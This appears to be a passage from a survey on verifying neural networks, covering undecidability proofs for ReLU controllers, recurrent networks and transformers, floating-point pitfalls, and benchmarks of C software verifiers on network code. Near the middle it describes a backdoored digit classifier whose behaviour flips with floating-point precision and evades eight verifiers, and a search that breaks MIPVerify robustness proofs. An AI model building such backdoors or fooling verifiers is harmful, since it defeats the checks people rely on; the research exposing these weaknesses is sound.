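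Unrolling also repeats a loop for every call to its function, so a loop of N passes in a function called K times becomes N · K copies of the loop's body. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, tested this on ML-KEM, a standard encryption method with loops of exactly 256 passes. Full unrolling would in principle give a complete proof, but ESBMC exceeded the ten-minute limit and CBMC used nearly all of it. They instead prove once that a function meets a short specification, then use the specification in place of the function's body at every call. On a synthetic example with ten passes and ten calls, this cut the time from 42 to 1.8 seconds. Like an invariant, the specification has to be strong enough, or the tool may report violations that the program doesn't have.

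A fully connected feedforward network has no short form comparable to a loop, because its table of weights is already about as long as its unrolled code. A network that performs 2⁶⁴ multiplications requires a file with 2⁶⁴ weights.

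## What happens when a ReLU network runs inside a loop?

Controllers in cars and aircraft run the same feedforward network many times a second, so even a small network can execute for any number of passes. Each pass is still loop-free, and checking a single pass is NP-complete and therefore decidable, so if verification becomes undecidable when the network runs repeatedly, the loop is the cause.

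### A network that simulates a counter machine

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study loops with two parts. The plant is the thing under control, such as a car. The controller is a ReLU network N that reads the plant's state x and chooses an action u, and the plant P then moves to its next state:

```
while (1) {
    assert(!bad(x));
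    u = N(x);
    x = P(x, u);
}
```

The question is whether any allowed starting state can lead to a bad state after some number of passes through the loop. Linear inequalities describe the allowed starting states and the bad states, as in a verification query.

With a complicated plant, the problem can be undecidable even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore use the simplest possible plant, P(x, u) = u, which only copies the network's output into the next state.

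Their proof uses two-counter machines, the two-integer programs that Minsky showed to be capable of any computation. Such a machine has numbered lines and four kinds of instruction. INC(i) adds 1 to counter i. DEC(i) subtracts 1, unless the counter is already 0. JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0 and otherwise goes on to the next line. STOP ends the run. For example, the machine

```
0: INC(0)
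1: INC(0)
2: JZ(0, 5)
3: DEC(0)
4: JZ(1, 2)
5: STOP
```

raises counter 0 to 2, counts it back down and stops after nine steps. Line 4 always jumps, because counter 1 stays at 0. If line 3 were INC(0), the machine would run forever. Three integers describe its situation at any moment: the current line p and the counters c₀ and c₁.

The network has to turn these three integers into their next values. For each line ℓ it first computes a number a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other integer p. One formula that does this is

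a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 · ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1).

With a, a small gadget can carry out each instruction:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New p | New c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | p + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | p + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, m) | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) · ReLU(a − c₀) | c₀ |

In the last row, ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if line ℓ is current and the counter is 0. The new p is then m. If line ℓ isn't current, a is 0 and every gadget returns its inputs unchanged.

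All the gadgets run in parallel, and the network adds their outputs and subtracts the extra copies of the old state. The example machine has five gadgets, since STOP doesn't need one. On line 3 with c₀ = 2, four gadgets return 2 and the DEC gadget returns 1. The total is 9, and subtracting four copies of the old value leaves 1, the correct new value. On the STOP line, all five gadgets return their inputs, so the state never changes again.

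The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and a state is bad if p is the number of the STOP line. The loop reaches a bad state exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm that could verify all such loops would solve the halting problem. The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. Only the width of the hidden layers grows with the number of instructions.

A single hidden layer is also enough, but the network then needs more inputs and outputs. Schilling and Zimmermann place the layers of the deep network side by side, and each pass feeds the output of one layer into the next. Seven passes then compute what the deep network computes in one. They also add seven extra values, and each pass moves a single 1 to the next position in a cycle. They check the state only when the 1 is back where it started, so that intermediate results don't count as bad states.

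The proof uses only one starting state, so the only unknown is the number of passes through the loop. In the NP-hardness proof for single networks, by contrast, the difficulty was finding the right input among exponentially many. The network can also be fixed, because some two-counter machines are universal, meaning that they can read a program from their starting counters. For a network that simulates such a machine, no algorithm can tell from the starting state whether the loop will ever reach a bad state.

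However, the counters must be able to grow without limit. If a computer stores each of the three numbers in 32 bits, the system has at most 2⁹⁶ states, so verifying it is decidable, as it is for any program with finite memory.

### Searching one pass at a time

For many plants the problem is at least semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm always halts if the loop can reach a bad state but may run forever if it can't. With one starting state, the algorithm can run the loop and wait for a bad state, but with infinitely many it must track whole sets of states. This works if the plant, like a ReLU network, turns a set described by linear inequalities into finitely many sets of the same kind.

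Schilling and Zimmermann prove that, for a larger class of plants, a procedure can detect a reachable bad state whenever one exists. For each k, they build an automaton that reads the infinite binary expansions of real numbers and represents k passes of the loop, then check whether any allowed start leads to a bad state. This is bounded model checking with an increasing bound. The class includes plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control. It also includes the plant that only copies its input, for which the problem is already undecidable, so no algorithm can decide it for the whole class.

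### Stability

Engineers often want a controller to bring a system back to rest. A system is globally asymptotically stable if every starting state leads towards 0 and states that start close enough to 0 stay close to it. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) proves that this property is undecidable for linear systems with a ReLU controller, where, from state x, the next state is Ax plus B times the network's output.

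The proof builds on an earlier theorem about saturated linear systems. These multiply the state by a matrix D at each step and then cut off every value above 1 or below −1. Two ReLUs can do the cutting:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

For x = 3 this gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and for x = 0.5 it gives 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5. If A is zero and B is the identity matrix, the plant again only copies the network's output, and a network with one hidden layer computes sat(Dx). An algorithm that decided stability for networks would therefore also decide it for saturated systems, which no algorithm can do.

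After the first step, all values in this system lie between −1 and 1. Limiting the size of the numbers therefore doesn't make verification decidable if they can still have any number of digits.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has the loop built in. It processes a sequence one item at a time, and at each step it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the next item. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such networks can simulate any Turing machine. The networks in their proof use a ReLU cut off at 1 as the activation function, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

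The network can store a whole stack of bits in one number by writing each 0 bit as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 bit as the base-4 digit 3. The stack with 1 on top and 0 below becomes 0.31 in base 4, or 0.8125. To read the top bit, the network computes 4 · 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25 and clamps the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 1. If the top bit were 0, the result would be negative and clamping would give 0. To remove the top bit, the network computes 4 · 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, which is 0.1 in base 4. Two stacks can serve as the two halves of a Turing machine's tape.

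Bollig proves a related result for recurrent networks that classify sequences. For networks with a ReLU hidden layer and a sigmoid output, it is undecidable whether the network accepts any sequence (the emptiness problem). Most questions about what such networks accept are therefore undecidable too.

Bollig's proof starts from a puzzle by Emil Post that no algorithm can solve in every case. Given a list of pairs of bit strings, the task is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs whose first strings, joined together, equal their second strings, joined together. For example, taking (10, 101) and then (11, 1) gives 1011 both times.

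A recurrent network can read a sequence of pairs of bit strings and turn the two joined strings into fractions. Each new bit u changes a fraction p to (p + u)/2, so 1011 takes p from 0 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and then 0.8125. If the two fractions are p₁ and p₂, then q = (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2 is 1/2 when they are equal. A network that can test only whether a value is large enough can check whether q(1 − q) reaches 1/4, which happens only at q = 1/2. Bollig first builds these calculations as probabilistic automata, which choose their next state at random, and then constructs a network whose neurons store the probability of each state.

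Every bit adds a digit to the fractions, so the proof fails if the number of digits is limited. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose D hidden values have k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Its emptiness can then be decided by searching a finite graph. One of Bollig's exercises gets the same effect by replacing the ReLUs in the hidden layer with step functions, which output only 0 or 1.

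### Transformers reading inputs of bounded length

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, read a sequence of n tokens, such as words or parts of words. In an attention layer, each position scores the other positions and averages their contents, weighted by the scores. A small feedforward network, often with ReLUs, then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, but each layer processes all n positions, so a program for one pass has loops bounded by n.

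If that length is limited, the loops can be unrolled. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a transformer accepts any input of at most n tokens. The problem is decidable for every transformer that a computer can run. It is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as n marks, because an accepted input is then short enough to serve as a certificate. If n is written in binary, inputs can be exponentially longer than the written form of n, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Both hardness results concern exact or sufficiently precise arithmetic, and the upper bounds assume only that a pass takes polynomial time.

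Verification is hard even without ReLUs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that verifying that a transformer never produces a certain output on bounded inputs is co-NP-complete. The problem is co-NP-hard even for transformers with two single-head attention layers, no feedforward layers, and numbers of only about log n bits.

### One pass over inputs of any length

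Without a limit on input length, verification can be undecidable even when the transformer runs only once. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove this with a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles from a given set can fill a triangle of some size so that neighbours match. The triangle's rows can represent successive steps of a Turing machine.

The input lists the tiles row by row, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on. If the tile at position k in the input is in row i, the matching tile in the next row is at position k + i + 1. The transformer works out each tile's row from its position, an attention head looks up the matching tile, and a ReLU network checks that the two fit. One pass can therefore check the record of a computation of any length, but the transformer doesn't perform the computation. The record is part of the input, as in the proof for polynomials with integer inputs.

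The proof uses hard attention, in which a position averages only over the positions with the highest score, and positional encodings that grow with the input length n. It still holds when numbers are limited to about log n bits. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for a simpler model, with two layers of standard softmax attention and no information about positions. It shows that such transformers can test polynomial equations whose variables are the counts of different tokens, which allows a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem.

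Averaging can do the multiplication. Suppose an input of ten tokens contains two a's and three b's. A first layer can compute the fraction of b's, 0.3. In the second layer, each a contributes 0.3 and every other token contributes 0, so the average is 0.06, the product of 0.2 and 0.3. This result also holds with about log n bits. The case of a single softmax layer is still open, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*.

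With a fixed number of bits, verification becomes decidable again. Attention can distinguish only finitely many situations, so any long enough accepted input contains a stretch we can remove without changing the result. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this to show that if a transformer with periodic positional encodings accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary encodings, the problem is decidable and NEXPTIME-hard.

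Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position copies from just one other position. Their hard cases also use masking, so each position sees only the tokens before it. Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts no input at all (emptiness), or whether two of them accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The upper bound holds for weights that are arbitrary fractions, and the lower bound needs only integers with a fixed number of bits. They also point out that floating-point versions must fix the order of additions.

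Such a transformer can accept only inputs made of blocks numbered in binary (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), by comparing each number with the one before. With N-bit numbers, one round of counting has 2ᴺ blocks. The input can contain many rounds, each recording a Turing machine's tape at one step, with one cell per block. Attention can look up a cell's previous contents by finding the last block with the same number. A small transformer can therefore check computations with an exponentially long tape, and its shortest accepted input can be doubly exponentially long. Checking Boolean programs with loops needs only polynomial memory, so a fixed-precision transformer that runs once can be harder to verify than a finite-memory program that loops.

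### Generating text

Language models generate text in a loop, adding each new token to the input of the next pass. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can carry out any computation this way. Earlier proofs assumed hard attention.

They also simulate counter machines. Each generated token records one step of the machine, and a counter's value is the number of steps that raised it minus the number that lowered it. After five steps of the example machine, the text contains two tokens for INC(0) and one for DEC(0), so counter 0 stands at 1. Attention can compare these counts because it can compute each kind of token's share of the text. When the order of the input tokens matters, the proof also uses relative positional encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens. The weights have a fixed number of bits,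 but the text can grow without limit, so no algorithm can decide for every such model whether it will ever generate a particular token.

A limit on the number of generated tokens removes this problem. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) cites a proof that certain transformers with a polynomial limit solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. To check a single prompt, one can then run the model. If the model always picks its most likely token, deciding whether any prompt up to a given length leads to a forbidden token is in NP, because such a prompt is a certificate that can be checked by running the model.

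| Transformer | Numbers | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|---|
| one pass, at most n tokens, n in unary | any with polynomial-time evaluation | NP-complete |
| one pass, at most n tokens, n in binary | any with polynomial-time evaluation | NEXPTIME-complete |
| one pass, any length, hard attention with growing positional encodings | exact or about log n bits | undecidable |
| one pass, any length, two softmax layers | exact or about log n bits | undecidable |
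| one pass, any length, periodic positional encodings | fixed number of bits | in NEXPTIME |
| one pass, any length, unique hard attention with masking | fractions or fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| generation without a length limit, softmax | weights with a fixed number of bits | undecidable |

The NP-completeness and NEXPTIME-completeness results hold for classes that include the hard-attention transformers in the third row. A deployed language model has a maximum text length and fixed-width numbers, so its verification is decidable in principle. However, with 100,000 possible tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length, too many to check one by one.

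### Unrolling a network controller

The methods for program loops also work for loops around networks. Suppose a tank starts with a water level x between 4 and 6, one unit flows in every minute, and a network with a single ReLU controls the outflow:

```
assume(x >= 4 && x <= 6);
while (1) {
    assert(x < 7);
    u = x - 5;
    if (u <= 0) u = 0;
    x = x + 1 - 0.5*u;
}
```

In exact arithmetic, unrolling finds no violation at any depth. The level starts at 6, rises to 6.5 and then 6.75, and is 7 − 2⁻ᵏ after k passes. Because the level never repeats a value, the search never covers every reachable state.

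In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the program has a bug. The numbers just below 7 are 2⁻⁵⁰ apart, so the computer rounds the level to exactly 7 on the 51st pass. A check of 50 passes misses the bug, and a proof for exact real numbers would wrongly rule it out.

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) verify agents controlled by a recurrent ReLU network. They unroll the network into a feedforward one that is equivalent for a fixed number of steps, then check properties in a simple temporal logic, such as whether something happens within the next five steps. The answers are exact for runs of that length but don't cover longer runs.

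In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) verify controllers for computer networks, including ones for video streaming and internet congestion. They combine bounded model checking with k-induction and partly automatic invariant inference, which let them prove properties that earlier methods couldn't handle, for runs of any length.

### Invariants for networks

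In exact arithmetic, the single invariant x < 7 is enough to prove the assertion for all time. If x is at most 5, the next level is at most 6. If x is between 5 and 7, the next level is x/2 + 3.5, which is again below 7. In floating-point arithmetic this invariant fails, because a level of 7 − 2⁻⁵⁰ is followed by a level of 7, but the weaker invariant x ≤ 7 holds.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents a method that searches for invariants automatically. The invariants bound each hidden value from above and below by linear functions of time. An ordinary network verifier can then replace the hidden state with arbitrary numbers within those bounds and check a feedforward network whose size doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. A successful check proves the network correct, but if the bounds are too loose, the method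 can fail on a correct network. In the paper's experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

Korda's method proves stability by finding a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state x a number V(x) ≥ 0 that falls by at least |x|² on each pass through the loop. For the rule x → x/2, V(x) = 4x²/3 works, because it falls from 4x²/3 to x²/3. The total fall can't exceed the starting value, so the values of |x|² have a finite sum and x must approach 0. Korda searches for polynomials V with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and tests the method on systems with up to 50 state variables and networks with several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers. Finding such a V proves that the system is stable. If the search fails, one can try polynomials of higher degree, but because stability is undecidable, no algorithm can calculate in general the degree at which one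 can give up.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) take the invariant from control theory. They start with a control envelope, which describes the safe actions in each state, and a proof that any controller that stays within it is safe forever. The proof covers the plant's continuous motion, so the network verifier only has to show that the network always picks an action from the envelope. In a standard test case on avoiding mid-air collisions, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and found the regions with counterexamples in others.

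Often the loop is part of a larger program that calls the network. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) combines a program analyser with a network analyser for this case. The program analyser computes which values can reach the network, the network analyser computes which outputs it can return, and they repeat this until the results cover every pass of the loop. A proof is therefore valid for runs of any length, but an alarm may be false because the computed sets can include values that never occur. The paper evaluates the method on 26 variants of a simplified driving task.

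## How well do program checkers work on network code?

Once a feedforward network is written as C code, a software verifier can in principle check it like any other program. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight verifiers on 912 programs. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools did best on single layers and functions, and much worse on whole networks.

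### Why check the code at all

Network verifiers usually assume exact real numbers, but rounding can break even a very simple property. The activation function SoftSign,

x / (|x| + 1),

never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does. Manino and colleagues compare x = 15 with x = 15 + 3 · 2⁻²⁰, which is about 15.000003. For the first number the result is exactly 15/16, or 0.9375. For the second, the exact denominator is 16 + 3 · 2⁻²⁰, but floating-point numbers above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, and this one falls halfway between two of them. The computer rounds it up to 16 + 4 · 2⁻²⁰. The denominator has now grown by a larger fraction than the numerator, and the result drops to about 0.93749994.

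A proof has to cover every input, so an error in the eighth decimal place can invalidate it even though such an error rarely matters, and an attacker can search for the inputs where it does. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such inputs for MIPVerify, a tool that proves the robustness of image classifiers. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to the pixels alters the label. They started from the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, then adjusted the pixels at random in steps of at most two ten-millionths, keeping the adjustments that brought the label closer to changing. The label changed in 82 of 320 cases, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The cases combined 64 images with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning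 library. The search succeeded on half of the images against the least accurate of the five, which is also a fast one.

A malicious designer can do more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add a neuron to a digit classifier that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The expression (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1 with 64-bit floating-point numbers but 0 with 32-bit ones, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The rest of the network can use this value to switch between normal and harmful behaviour, so the same weights classify 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other versions depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten at once. All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed both the change in precision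 and the hardest of the three order-based versions, although none of the test environments triggered that version.

These attacks rely on images chosen so that the proof barely holds, or on networks built to deceive the verifier. Ordinary networks may be less fragile. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties of trained networks for which network verifiers had reported a violation, and replayed the counterexamples in 32-bit C code. They reproduced a violation for all but two. However, they tested only reported violations, so their results can't be used to estimate how many proofs would fail.

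According to Szász and colleagues, some existing methods would give valid proofs if they followed the exact order, precision and rounding of the deployed computation. C code fixes the order, but the C99 standard lets each implementation decide how accurate its floating-point operations are. On large parallel systems, even the order can vary between runs, and *TAO* (2025) lists operation scheduling as one cause.

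### A benchmark with known answers

Before 2023, people who ran software verifiers on network code, such as Sena and colleagues with their quantised networks, relied on a single tool and had no independent way to tell how often it was wrong. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) therefore published *NeuroCodeBench*, a set of 607 programs with known answers. They gave six verifiers 900 seconds and 6 GB of memory per program, and all six had a high ratio of wrong to correct verdicts.

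The second version, which the 2025 study uses, has 912 programs. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462, so a tool can't score well by always giving the same answer. Of these programs, 201 test parts of a network, such as an activation function or a layer with at most ten values, and the other 711 contain whole networks with up to about 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues generated the C code with two converters made for microcontrollers, small chips that run a single self-contained program.

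The programs' correct answers come from several sources. A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so these were all tested. Some other programs have a known answer because of how they were built, and others have a counterexample that shows that the property fails. The least reliable answers are for 125 programs whose properties network verifiers had found to hold. Those verdicts assume real-number arithmetic, so a software verifier that found a genuine violation caused by rounding would be marked wrong. No tool reported a violation in any of the 125, so this didn't affect the results.

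Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processor cores per program. Each ran in the version and with the settings that its developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers.

### What the eight tools returned

| Tool | Correct: property holds | Correct: property fails | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
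| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

(The text of the study gives CBMC 440 programs without a verdict, but only 420 fits the total of 912.)

CBMC solved by far the most programs, 371, but it also raised 121 false alarms, which were its only errors. They made up 28% of the 426 programs in which it reported a violation. On the 450 programs where the property holds, it raised a false alarm almost twice as often as it found a proof. ESBMC solved 162 programs and made no mistakes.

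False alarms are less harmful than wrong proofs if the tool returns the inputs that supposedly cause the violation. CBMC does, so a user can run the program on them and discard the report if the violation doesn't occur. With this check, CBMC would be a good bug finder on these programs, since it found 305 of the 462 real violations. PeSCo's ten errors are wrong proofs, which can't be checked so simply.

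Many of the false alarms come from mathematical functions such as `exp` and `tanh`. Their code is in the C standard library, so a verifier given only the calls has no definition of what they compute. CBMC assumes that most of these functions can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, so it reports violations that can't happen. Other tools reject the program. 2LS, for example, stops if the program calls a function on a fixed list.

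Manino and colleagues then added source code for these functions from the C library MUSL to the programs. CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while their numbers of correct verdicts changed little. But the extra code gave the tools more to analyse. ESBMC solved 15 fewer programs and raised three false alarms, and CPAchecker went from no errors to 17.

Only 180 of the 912 programs call such functions, and a ReLU needs none of them, so better library support alone would not make the tools work on ReLU networks.

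### ESBMC since 2018

The study's five authors all help develop ESBMC. They say they did not change it for the experiments and treated it like the other tools. But the 607 programs of the first benchmark were public before the 2024 competition, and all participating developers could use them to find bugs. ESBMC's clean record therefore comes partly from work on the same kind of program, though it also covers the 305 programs that were new in the second version.

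The study also ran older and newer versions of ESBMC on the 912 programs:

| SV-COMP edition | Correct | Wrong proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a bug in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, which made the tool report far too many programs as correct. In 2023 it reported 555 proofs, of which 210 were wrong. Many of the other 345 were probably right only by luck, because a year later, without the bug, the tool could prove just 76. Nobody noticed the problem until the first benchmark appeared, even though ESBMC had been competing every year. Network code doesn't need k-induction, because its loops have fixed bounds.

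The 2026 version solves half as many programs as the 2025 version, and the study gives no reason. Whether this is a step back depends on how heavily wrong proofs are penalized. Under the competition's rules, described in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), a correct proof earns two points and a correctly reported violation earns one, while a false alarm loses 16 points and a wrong proof loses 32. If the competition accepted all their counterexamples, the 2025 version would score 45 points on the benchmark and the 2026 version would score 173.

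The benchmark has been part of SV-COMP since the 2026 edition. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* places the network programs in a category with other floating-point code. The category has 1,400 tasks and a maximum score of 2,371. The ESBMC entry has the highest score in this category, 1,009 (SV-COMP, 2026). CPAchecker has 824, UAutomizer 757, Pinaka −351, and CBMC −785. CBMC and Pinaka took part without the support of a development team. Because the scores cover the whole category, they don't show how well each tool did on networks. Manino and colleagues looked at the network programs separately and found that some tools had improved, but less than after the first benchmark.

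### Single layers and whole networks

The averages hide a large difference between parts of a network and whole ones:

| Programs | Number | Correct, average of eight tools | Correct, CBMC | Correct, ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 | 72 |
| activation functions | 57 | 25% | 23 | 27 |
| mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 22 | 25 |
| networks with limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 55 | 16 |
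| networks built from SAT formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 41 | 16 |
| networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 45 | 6 |
| recurrent networks, one to four steps | 80 | 5.9% | 36 | 0 |
| controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 80 | 0 |
| networks that estimate probabilities | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The single-digit averages for whole networks understate the performance of the best tool, CBMC, because several others solved none or almost none of these programs. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 257 of the 711 programs (36%) and wrong ones on 48. However, it proved only 66 properties in the entire benchmark, so at least 191 of its correct verdicts reported violations. ESBMC shows the same pattern. Among the networks with limited slope, every program it solved beyond the smallest network size contained a violation.

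The polynomial networks have a single input, and their properties concern an interval of length 0.1. Manino and colleagues settled all 96 by running the networks on every 32-bit number in the relevant range, while ESBMC solved six. Exhaustive testing can therefore beat a more sophisticated method on a network with one input, but it is no longer feasible with two or three.

The last two rows of the table come from a competition for network verifiers. Those verifiers had already reached a verdict on all of these properties, but for networks that compute with exact real numbers. The reinforcement learning networks have only two hidden layers, with at most 256 neurons in each.

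### From a formula to a network to C

The networks built from SAT formulas use the construction from the hardness proof. Manino and colleagues generated 96 formulas with 5 to 144 variables and one to six times as many clauses. Half of the formulas have a solution. To make these, they first picked the solution and then added random clauses that it satisfies.

For the other half they started from a contradiction, "a and not a", and made it longer. At each step they picked a clause C and a variable b that doesn't occur in it, and replaced C with the two clauses

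(C or b) and (C or not b).

Whatever the value of b, one of the two reduces to C, so the new formula has a solution only if the old one did. The contradiction therefore remains after many steps, though it is hard to find.

The gadgets from the hardness proof turn each formula into a network with one hidden layer, and a converter turns the network into C. For a formula with five variables, the main part of the program looks roughly like this:

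```
for (i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    x[i] = any_float();
    assume(x[i] >= 0 && x[i] <= 1);
}
network(x, y);
assert(!(y[0] >= 1 && y[1] <= 0));
```

The condition inside the assertion is the forbidden set from the hardness proof, so the assertion can fail exactly when the formula has a solution.

ESBMC solved all twelve programs with five variables and four with eight, for a total of 16 out of 96. It took much longer on formulas without a solution, and as the networks grew, it ran out of time on those first. CBMC solved 41 programs but also reported solutions for 24 of the 48 formulas that have none. When Manino and colleagues ran its supposed counterexamples, the assertion did not fail. PeSCo made the opposite error and produced ten wrong proofs for formulas that have a solution. Pinaka solved one program, and the other four tools solved none.

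Formulas this small are trivial in their original form, since five variables have only 32 combinations of true and false, which a person can check on paper. The C program has the same answer as the formula, but each variable has become a floating-point number between 0 and 1. Each number has about a billion possible values, so there are around 10⁴⁵ combinations. The solver has to work out that only 32 of them matter by reasoning about sums that round at every step.

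For the larger networks, ESBMC may not have started solving. Its memory use rose with network size, then fell sharply above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues suspect that ESBMC ran out of time while still building the formula from the code. In theory this step should be easy, since the formula grows only in proportion to the unrolled program. If they are right, many of the timeouts result from how ESBMC processes long programs and have little to do with NP-completeness.

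The experiment measured how much current general-purpose tools can check in 15 minutes, with settings chosen for a competition on all kinds of C code. The timeouts are not evidence against treating networks as loop-free programs, because that depends on what the code computes. All 16 verdicts that ESBMC reached match the formulas.

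## Why do specialised network verifiers handle larger networks?

Software verifiers struggle with more than one layer of network code, but network verifiers have answered queries about a network with 138 million parameters. Both check what amounts to a loop-free program. Network verifiers handle larger networks mainly because they calculate ranges first and split into cases only where the ranges are inconclusive. The max network, with inputs between 0 and 1 and the property y ≤ 1, is enough to show each step.

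### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with the range of values it can take. For the three hidden sums, this gives

```
s = x₁ − x₂   from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1
t = x₂        from 0 to 1
u = −x₂       from −1 to 0
```

Since t is never negative, its ReLU outputs t′ = t. Since u is never positive, its ReLU outputs u′ = 0. Researchers call such ReLUs stable. (If x₂ = 0, the ReLU for t is strictly speaking inactive, but its output is 0 either way.) Only s can have either sign, so two of the eight activation patterns remain.

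The ranges also bound the output. Both s′ and t′ lie between 0 and 1, so y = s′ + t′ − u′ is at most 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove y ≤ 1. For y to reach 2, x₂ would have to be 0 in the first sum and 1 in the second, and interval arithmetic allows this because it treats s and t as unrelated.

This method is a form of abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. Fixing t′ and u′ prunes infeasible paths by removing every path on which x₂ is negative. If a program has loops, the analyser has to repeat the loop body until the ranges stop changing, and often has to widen the ranges to make them stop. A feedforward network has no loops, so it needs only one pass from the first layer to the last, with about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run.

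### The triangle relaxation

An unstable ReLU has a bend at 0, so no single linear equation describes it. Linear inequalities can still enclose it. If its input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, then

s′ ≥ 0, s′ ≥ s and s′ ≤ h(s − l)/(h − l).

In a graph of s′ against s, these three conditions mark out a triangle around the bent line. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used them in a verifier called Planet. In the max network, l is −1 and h is 1, so the last condition becomes s′ ≤ (s + 1)/2. Then

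y = s′ + x₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The bound improves from 2 to 1.5 because half of x₂ now cancels. The remaining error comes from the triangle. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, s is 0 and the real ReLU returns 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.5.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes such relaxations as sound but incomplete. An upper bound of 1 or less would prove the property, but a bound of 1.5 doesn't show whether the property holds.

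Ehlers also feeds the property back into the calculation. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 1.2. By the bound above, this requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4, so x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.4, and s lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The triangle for this narrower range gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 0.6)/2 ≤ 1.3.

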